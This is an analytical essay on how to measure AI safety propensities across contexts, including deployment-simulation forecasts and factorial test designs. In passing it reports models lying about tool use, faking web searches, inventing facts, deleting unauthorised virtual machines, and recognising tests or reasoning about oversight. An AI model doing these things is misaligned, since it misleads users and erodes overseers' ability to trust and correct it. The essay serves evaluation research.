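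Whether model-by-context variance counts as error depends on the purpose of the test. A company that will use a model only in the four contexts it tested doesn't need to generalise to others, so that variance is part of what it wants to measure. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) likewise notes that a questionnaire usually looks more reliable, and never less, when researchers treat its items as fixed instead of as a sample from a larger pool.

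### An inconclusive estimate

Gringras applied this theory to the scaffolding study. The analysis covers all four set-ups and all four benchmarks, but only five models, because Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy data. It gives G = 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

The estimate on its own suggests that the combined score is a poor guide to how the models would compare on other scaffolds and benchmarks. But the interval runs from no stable differences between the models to differences stable enough for most practical purposes, so the estimate isn't proof that models have no general safety trait. Gringras doesn't claim that they lack one, and concludes that the evidence can't justify basing deployment decisions on a single combined score.

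The interval is wide mainly because there are only five models. Gringras calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the original five, allowing repeats. Each draw contains 3.4 different models on average, and any given model is missing from about a third of the draws. Four of the models had overall safe-answer rates between 66.8% and 70.5%, while Opus 4.6 had a rate of 80.5%. Much of the measured spread therefore probably depends on whether a draw includes Opus.

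The lower limit of exactly zero also has a technical explanation. The variance between models is estimated by subtraction, which can give a negative result in a small sample. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) describes the usual convention of replacing negative estimates with zero. This convention would produce a limit of 0.000 if many draws showed no spread beyond the noise.

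The estimate of G varied widely under reasonable changes to the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.00 with the data before exclusions, and 0.37 with a method that could use Gemini's incomplete results. All three intervals included zero.

Gringras also projected that a study with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would have a G of 0.51. Most of the error came from models ranking differently on different benchmarks. If all of it did, the study's variances would be in almost the same ratio as the invented variances of 1 and 12, and reaching a G of 0.8 would take nearly 50 benchmarks. This projection is no more certain than the estimate it is based on.

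A low G in this study could also occur if models have several stable traits, because the benchmarks measure different behaviours. A model that is always truthful and always sycophantic has two stable traits, but its standing changes between benchmarks, which lowers G. A test of whether *one* trait is stable has to keep the behaviour the same and change only the context.

### One factor or several

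*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of underlying variables that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) applied it to 24 models' scores on 37 behaviours, from honesty to sabotage, tested in 904 scenarios, many with several turns. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. Petrova and Burden compare the general factor behind this pattern to *g*, the factor psychologists use to explain the same pattern in people's mental test scores. Self-preservation was an exception, because models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on the general factor.

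The result favours a broad trait, but other things could produce the same pattern. One model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged all the answers. Its scores agreed well with human ratings on 50 scenarios (a correlation of 0.84), but if it consistently preferred a certain style of writing, models with that style would score higher on everything. More capable models may also do better on all the scenarios, in which case the factor would partly measure capability. The sample is also small, with 24 models for an analysis of 37 behaviours.

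A larger analysis, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor fitted the data poorly. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models. Three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

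Refusal strictness shows why one scale from unsafe to safe doesn't work for these benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores for answering harmless requests. This may also explain part of the disagreement with Petrova and Burden, whose judge gave top marks only to replies that were both appropriate and helpful. Under that rule, a model loses marks whether it refuses everything or nothing.

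Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per question at temperature 0, without scaffolds. Their factors therefore describe how behaviours correlate in direct calls, and we can't tell from them whether a model that refuses strictly in direct calls would also do so as an agent.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) measured one behaviour, refusal of harmful requests, in different languages. Refusals of very different kinds of harm were correlated closely enough for a single factor to account for them, which supports a narrow trait. But the effect of language depended on the model family. Claude and GPT models were safer in English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were safer in other languages. Both theories from psychology seem to apply, with a model having a general tendency to refuse whose strength varies by language in an if-then pattern.

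The size of a model's stable part also depends on which contexts researchers choose. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five persona prompts, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one, and scored how well the answers matched a set of values. The persona explained 79% of the variance in scores and the model 21%. The model's share would have been larger if the five personas had differed only slightly. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them must include any differences in how individual models respond to particular personas. If the 21% includes those differences, the stable part is less than 21%.

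### A propensity as a position on a scale

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have the most developed case for a *latent trait*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains behaviour on many different items. They build on *item response theory*, which exam designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its standard form, the probability of success on an item is

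P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how steeply the probability of success rises with ability. The probability is one half when θ = b, and it always increases as ability increases.

A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two of these curves:

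P = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)).

The first curve lowers the probability of success when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it when the model has too much. The model usually succeeds in the *ideal band* between l and u. The scaling factor A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The adjusted steepness is a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the band's width. This adjustment makes the sides steeper for narrow bands and keeps the probability near one half at each limit. As u goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve, so their model treats a capability as a propensity that can never be too high for a task.

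One of their examples offers a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. On a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion, the ideal band runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, a model at −1 has a 100% chance of choosing the best option under the formula. The chance falls to 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2, where the model is usually too cautious to gamble. A very reckless model also fails, because it goes for the $500.

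To estimate θ, they first wrote a rubric describing levels of the propensity from −3 to +3, which GPT-4.1 used to set the limits of each item's band. The tested model then answers the items, and a program finds the value of θ that makes the model's successes and failures most probable. For example, if a model succeeds on items with a band from −3 to 1 but fails on items with a band from 0 to 3, its θ is probably below 0. In principle, the result doesn't depend on the mix of items or on which other models took the test.

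They tested four propensities:

- preferring red or blue objects
- avoiding or seeking risk
- introversion or extraversion
- *ultracrepidarianism*, giving opinions on things one doesn't know about

For each one, they wrote roughly 250 easy three-option questions, so that lack of skill would rarely cause a failure. Twelve models answered the questions without a system prompt and under seven system prompts designed to push the models to levels from −3 to +3.

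The prompts usually worked. For most combinations of model and propensity, the intended and measured levels had a correlation of at least 0.9, with exceptions such as Nemo on introversion (0.12). Without prompts, the models still differed considerably. On risk, Llama 3.2 was at −2.79 and a small DeepSeek model based on Llama was at 1.10. On the gambling question, the formula with a = 1 would give them a 63% and a 49% chance, respectively, of choosing the best option, for opposite reasons.

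### Results on held-out tasks

If propensities are real traits, they should help predict behaviour on tasks that weren't used to measure them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They gave some classifiers only the question's demands on 18 capabilities, and gave others its propensity limits as well. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

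The first test used 360 questions about short passages, half of which couldn't be answered from the passage. A model prone to ultracrepidarianism, or giving opinions on things it doesn't know about, should answer the unanswerable questions anyway. The table gives average AUROC by the level the researchers' prompt aimed for.

| Prompted level of ultracrepidarianism | Capabilities only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four propensities |
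|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (too hesitant) | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 (too ready to answer) | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Propensities added at most 0.02 on average. Twelve models then took six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, including questions from civil service and law school entrance tests. When the classifiers were trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, propensities added only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When the classifiers were tested on a benchmark they had not been trained on, propensities added 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068). The gain is small, but it appears in the harder test, which is closer to predicting behaviour in a new context.

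But the information added to the classifiers was the limits that GPT-4.1 had assigned to the questions, not the model's θ. The results show that these limits help predict where a model fails. They don't directly show that a model's position, measured on one set of tasks, predicts its behaviour on another, although the paper's abstract presents them that way. A direct test would estimate θ for several unprompted models on the synthetic questions, use the formula to predict each model's answers elsewhere, and check whether these predictions are more accurate than those made by giving every model the same θ.

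### Prompted levels and harmless propensities

A critic can also object that the researchers created most of the variation with prompts. If a measure of safety behaviour changes when the prompt changes, this shows that the measure works, but not that the model has a stable trait. High steerability even counts against a broad trait, because it means the operator's instructions can outweigh the model's own tendencies.

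Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer a partial reply. They use steering to check that the method detects shifts of a known direction and size, and suggest that it could also measure how well a model resists being pushed. They report unprompted levels separately, and these differ between models. In the first held-out test, the gain was also about as large under the neutral prompt as under the biased ones. This is a good defence of the method, but the unprompted levels come from one set of questions per propensity, so they don't show that a model's level would be the same in another setting.

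Another objection is that most of these propensities have little to do with safety. A preference for red is harmless, and so is introversion. Ultracrepidarianism, or answering without knowing, is the closest to a safety problem because it leads a model to invent facts. Risk aversion could matter for an agent that handles money. Deception and sabotage may behave differently from these propensities, because a model has an incentive to hide them during a test but no obvious incentive to hide a colour preference. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks, agent work and social settings, but leave this to future work.

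They also accept that describing a model's propensity might take two numbers instead of one. This would bring the method closer to Fleeson's theory, in which people differ in how much their behaviour varies as well as in their average behaviour. Two models could both average 0 on risk, while one stays near 0 and the other swings between being reckless and being too cautious to act.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, some more closely related to safety, such as the need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each intended to separate two neighbouring levels, and GPT-5.1 assigned limits to them without access to the intended ones. Both limits matched the intended ones exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level for 83.2%. The rate of exact matches ranged from 6.2% for psychopathy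 to 62.1% for cooperativeness.

The agreement shows that two language models read the rubrics in roughly the same way. It doesn't show that the questions measure what their names suggest, and the researchers point out that there is no ground truth for the limits. They also didn't estimate θ for any model. Every intended band reaches one end of the scale, so no single question was written to penalise both too much and too little of a propensity. Combining questions that penalise too much with questions that penalise too little can still locate a model between the extremes. The most useful feature for testing stability is the set of ten high-stakes settings the researchers specified for each propensity, such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Evaluators could estimate θ separately in each setting and see whether the models keep their order.

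### Telling a trait from a profile

To distinguish a trait from an if-then profile, evaluators would have to test the same models twice in the same kinds of context, with new items the second time. The table shows three possible results for two invented models, C and D. Each cell lists instances of misbehaviour per 1,000 turns in chat, role-play and agent runs, in that order, from samples large enough to make chance error negligible.

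| Pattern (invented) | Model | First test | Second test, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | C | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 6, 7 |
| Trait | D | 4, 10, 16 | 4, 9, 17 |
| If-then profile | C | 1, 4, 16 | 1, 5, 15 |
| If-then profile | D | 6, 10, 5 | 7, 9, 5 |
| Neither | C | 1, 12, 8 | 9, 3, 9 |
| Neither | D | 10, 2, 9 | 3, 13, 5 |

In the first pattern, agent runs are riskier than chat for both models, but C is safer in every context. The variance between models is large compared with the model-by-context variance, so G is high and one number is enough to rank them. In the second and third patterns, both models average 7 in both tests, so a single score can't separate them. In the second, the if-then profile appears again with new items, so an operator who knows it can choose C for chat and D for agent runs. In the third, the rates depend on the particular items, and labels such as "role-play" don't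 predict anything.

A study that tests each kind of context only once can't distinguish the last two patterns, because both produce a large model-by-context variance and a low G. This is another reason not to read Gringras's estimate as evidence against stable dispositions. Angell and colleagues' experiments with reworded harmful requests suggest that some variation does come from individual wordings, which even a detailed profile wouldn't capture.

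A high G also doesn't prove that a test measures the intended trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared questionnaire items that describe the same trait in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree that they worry a lot and disagree that they are relaxed. People mostly answered this way, but the differences between models came mainly from a bias towards one end of the answer scale, regardless of the item's content. Such a bias could be very stable, which would raise G even if the questionnaire didn't measure anxiety. A safety test has a similar problem if a model refuses everything, so evaluators need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

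Researchers can separate some of these biases from genuine patterns. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair (2026) had models rate a large set of words and divided the variance into what the models agreed on, each model's general bias, and each model's particular reactions to particular words. These particular reactions accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance, clearly more than chance would produce. The same method would work for safety tests in which every model faces every context, although rating words is very different from misbehaving.

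Item response theory can also flag individual models that a trait doesn't describe. If a model fails easy items and passes hard ones, no single θ explains its answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for models whose system prompt told them to be extra cautious on some test items. The method caught at least 80% of them, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. An evaluator who finds such a model should report its rates for each kind of context, since its average would hide the inconsistency.

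The evidence so far fits neither a single "safety" trait nor complete dependence on context. Refusal strictness looks like a narrow trait, at least in direct calls, and the language results suggest it comes with if-then patterns that differ between model families. There is much less evidence on deception, sabotage and attacks outside an agent's instructions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped places between two tests of unauthorised attacks, which could reflect a stable if-then profile or an accident of the two set-ups. Several new versions of each test would help to decide, because a stable profile should produce the same reversal again.

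## Sampling contexts from real use

Evaluators who write their own test items have to guess which contexts matter and how often each one arises. A developer that already has users can draw contexts from their conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes *deployment simulation*, in which OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model and counts how often the new model misbehaves. Unlike most safety tests, this method produces a forecast that the developer can check after release.

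### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. What remains is called a *prefix*.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
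4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. A language model then grades the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Let π_old be the context distribution during the old model's deployment and π_new the distribution during the new one's, with r_old and r_new as the two models' misbehaviour rates. The overall rate after release will be

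Σ π_new(c) · r_new(c), summed over all contexts c,

and the simulation estimates

Σ π_old(c) · r_new(c).

The forecast is therefore the new model's rate on the old model's contexts. It will be accurate if people use the new model much as they used the old one, and if the replay reproduces each context faithfully. A developer who assumes that the rate won't change is using Σ π_old(c) · r_old(c), which ignores any change in the model as well as any change in the contexts.

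The new model writes only one reply per prefix, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. In a long conversation, the new model has to continue from the old model's answers, which it might never have given itself.

OpenAI's researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four models that reason before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine included lying about tools and inventing facts.

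The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before any of them looked at the outcomes, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcomes but not produced entirely before release. The researchers later found two errors in the figures for the comparison methods, and correcting each one made the simulation look worse by comparison.

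### How good the forecasts were

One of those rival methods was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The researchers compared it with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

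The gap depends on only a few cases. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Nine of the 13 large changes came from the retrospective forecasts.

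Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 20 behaviours and three changes of model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any method that gets these differences roughly right will score well. In the published data for GPT-5.4, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

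The next table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
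| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which a developer would want to know before release. But it missed a similar rise in calculator hacking, and its forecast for invented facts was less accurate than using GPT-5.2's old rate as the prediction.

Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule measures how improbable the observed number of cases is under each forecast, so errors about common behaviours worsen the score most. Underestimating invented facts by a factor of 2.5 worsened it more than underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Without invented facts, the simulation would have had the better total score, but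 dropping its worst result after seeing the outcome would be unfair. The forecasts registered in March and April were not significantly better than assuming unchanged rates either.

The researchers point out that the simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. This is reasonable to report, because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of "no change" is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed.

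The simulation is more useful for comparing two models than for predicting an absolute rate. It underestimated harassment for both GPT-5.2 (37.6 simulated cases per 100,000, compared with 56.0 actual cases) and GPT-5.4 (36.5 compared with 63.4). Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's actual rate suggests a fall of about a third. Comparing the two simulated rates suggests almost no change, which is closer to the actual 13% rise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore compares one simulation with another, so that errors common to both largely cancel.

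All these checks use the same grader before and after release, so they test whether the simulation predicts what the grader will flag. If the grader always misses a kind of deception, neither the forecast nor the outcome will include it. This could become a bigger problem because the graders for misalignment read the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

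### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's researchers know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. They later audited a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence that the audit works, because it concerns only one fairly common behaviour.

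For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new kind it missed occurred no more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000, and would be very unlikely to appear fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times, which nobody has tested.

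To find out why some forecasts failed, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error in two:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate in the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate in that replay / actual rate).

The first factor shows the effect of changing the contexts, since the same model and test environment produced both rates. The second shows the effect of an unfaithful environment, since the model and the prefixes match the real ones. If the change in contexts doubles the estimate and the environment halves it, the two effects cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

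The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. OpenAI's researchers suspect that the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed this. As with the scaffolds, small differences in the software around a model can greatly change its misbehaviour rate.

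Later versions were more faithful. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. But those improvements changed the measurements so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 therefore remained the only one of these models for which OpenAI had made a blind forecast and checked it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had already called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases.

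The simulation predicted about as much disallowed content for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It showed no calculator hacking. Given the error for GPT-5.4, this result is reassuring only if the newer environment reproduces the browser tool well.

### Can a model tell a replay from real use?

Because the prefixes come from real conversations, they should contain few of the cues that reveal a test. The researchers compared three kinds of transcript: real conversations with GPT-5.2, replayed conversations and ordinary tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real use or a test, and other monitors looked for two signs in the chain of thought.

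| Material | Classified as a test | Model mentions being tested for alignment | Model reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

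The first column exaggerates the problem with ordinary tests. The classifier relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, and a model that can recognise an exam question when asked may not suspect anything while answering it. GPT-5.2 almost never reasoned about oversight on the AIME mathematics problems. In real use, the classifier's mistakes mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

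If a model can't tell a replayed conversation from real use, it is equally likely to suspect a test in both, even if it never says so. The replay then gives the right rate whether suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, and researchers don't need to measure awareness accurately. But the evidence for this covers one model in ordinary chat, and a later model might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies in a conversation.

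### Replaying agents' work

Replaying a session is much harder when the model is an agent, because the results depend on files, web pages and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict, such as leaking private data.

OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the coding agent Codex, and gave the simulator four aids:

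- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested realism by comparing the real ending of a session with a simulated one and trying to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, so the judge may miss the same flaws as the simulator. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol, as judge, picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

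Realistic tool results don't guarantee realistic rates of misbehaviour, but GPT-5.4's rates in a replay of its own coding sessions were close to its real ones, roughly within the margin of error. The original session helps the simulator less when the new model acts differently from the original one, and new kinds of misbehaviour may be most likely in those cases.

The method correctly predicted one important change in agent behaviour. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI staff began using Sol, monitoring found increases of similar size, although the absolute rates remained low. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. Some of the prefixes came from staff use of a near-final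 version of Sol, so the prediction was not based purely on an older model's traffic.

### How quickly use changes

A forecast from past conversations becomes less reliable as people change how they use a model. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Part of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, which OpenAI also updated between releases. The researchers drew their prefixes from a long period of past use, and now think the most recent conversations might give better forecasts.

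Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how user prompts differ across periods and regions in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They used MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). English prompts from different periods had an average score of 0.54, while prompts from different regions, such as California and Tokyo, scored only 0.05. Past traffic may therefore predict next month's overall rate fairly well but be a poor guide to users in a country the product has just entered.

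They also trained small models on prompts and answers from one period, region or group of users and tested them on another. A judge model compared their answers with those of rival models trained on data that matched the test, and the mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average. A slightly worse answer also loses, so this figure doesn't measure how much worse the answers were. The study measured the quality of answers and not their safety, so it shows that π changes but not how much a misbehaviour rate changes with it. OpenAI's figure of at most 2.5 for errors caused by changed contexts is better evidence about safety, although it covers only one change of model.

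### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't see private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could use public ones from WildChat instead. It had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are surprisingly good given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old and many were very short.

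The averages hide large errors in some categories. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real ones. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that, because 95% of all estimates were within a factor of 11. But GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the real rate, so old conversations can reveal a fault that no model had when people wrote them.

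Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can't easily tell that a model is hiding its doubts without reading its chain of thought.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies in the same contexts. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. The two rankings of these eleven models were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97.

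Everyday prompts and deliberate stress tests agree surprisingly closely. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a broad safety trait that also matters when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case we can learn little from either ranking about rare and serious misbehaviour. They don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

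With some computing and a good grader, an outside evaluator can therefore use public conversations to compare models on ordinary chat. Checking whether the results match real use still requires a developer's cooperation. OpenAI has published such a check only for its own models, and WildChat may suit those unusually well because its conversations are with older OpenAI models. Other developers could compare WildChat with their own traffic and publish the overall rates without releasing any conversations. A public collection of long agent sessions would help even more, because WildChat fails most badly on agents.

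### What past traffic leaves out

Even a developer with complete logs may not be able to use all of them. The main experiments covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history, and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. Someone planning a crime may well prefer a temporary chat, and a hospital that uses the model through the API can't assume that its own rate will be close to the forecast.

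New products create contexts that don't appear in past conversations. If a developer gives its chatbot access to users' bank accounts for the first time, past traffic has no examples of the model moving money. Users also give a more capable model harder and longer tasks, and attackers adapt by sharing prompts that work. OpenAI's researchers warn that their results do not show the forecasts would stay accurate after a large change in what models can do.

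Replaying a single reply also misses harm that builds up over many turns. A new model might gradually lead a distressed user towards a dangerous belief, but a replay wouldn't show this because the old model wrote the earlier replies. An agent can reach a harmful result through steps that each look harmless, and a grader that labels only the last turn may miss it.

A simulation can miss rare failures if its sample is too small. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI does not expect its version of the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled 100 million messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 500 times daily. Researchers could oversample prefixes that seem likely to cause trouble and correct for this afterwards,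 much as in importance sampling. That would not help if the failure depends on a tool that was never used in the old conversations. OpenAI therefore also runs tests in which people deliberately try to make the model fail, in contexts they choose.

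## Choosing and weighting contexts by design

For uses that past traffic doesn't cover, such as a chatbot's first access to bank accounts, evaluators have to invent contexts and decide how much each one should count.

Choosing which contexts to test is separate from deciding how much weight each one gets. Evaluators can run half their tests on a situation that makes up a thousandth of real use, as long as it gets only a thousandth of the weight in the overall rate.

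### Crossing the factors

In experimental design, a *factor* is a feature that the experimenter varies on purpose, and its *levels* are the values it can take. The things that move misbehaviour rates suggest at least six factors, shown here with two levels each:

- persona: the default Assistant, or a character assigned by the prompt
- scaffold: plain chat, or an agent with tools
- user: a professional, or a vulnerable person
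- stakes: a mistake wastes a few minutes, or destroys a company's records
- length: the first turn, or a turn after hours of earlier work
- signs of testing: clear, or absent

A *full factorial design* tests every combination, which here means 2⁶ = 64 kinds of context, or 3⁶ = 729 with three levels per factor. Every output contributes to all six comparisons, because half of the 64 combinations use tools, half have high stakes, and so on. The design also reveals *interactions*, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Gringras crossed models, scaffolds and benchmarks, and so could see that map-reduce made one model more sycophantic and another less.

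Sixty-four combinations may be too many to test if each needs a working simulation of a company's files. With a *fractional factorial design*, evaluators test only a balanced subset, but they can't separate some effects from each other. The next table shows three of the factors, with invented misbehaviour rates, and a design that includes only half of the combinations.

| Scaffold | Stakes | Signs of testing | Rate (invented) | Tested in the half design |
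|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Low | Clear | 1% | No |
| Chat | Low | Absent | 1% | Yes |
| Chat | High | Clear | 1% | Yes |
| Chat | High | Absent | 1% | No |
| Agent | Low | Clear | 1% | Yes |
| Agent | Low | Absent | 1% | No |
| Agent | High | Clear | 9% | No |
| Agent | High | Absent | 9% | Yes |

Signs of testing make no difference to this model, whose misbehaviour rate averages 3% with or without them. The rate is higher only when the model acts as an agent and the stakes are high. But in the four tested combinations, the rate averages 1% with signs of testing and 5% without, so an evaluator might conclude that the model behaves well because it recognises tests. Statisticians call this *aliasing*, and collecting more outputs from the same four combinations would not correct the mistake.

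With six two-level factors, a well-chosen half of the 64 combinations can separate the effects of single factors and pairs, provided that interactions among four or more factors are negligible. This assumption is risky for safety, because some models misbehave only when a particular cue is present. If a failure occurs only under one exact combination of the six factors' levels, a design with 16 of the 64 combinations has a one-in-four chance of including it.

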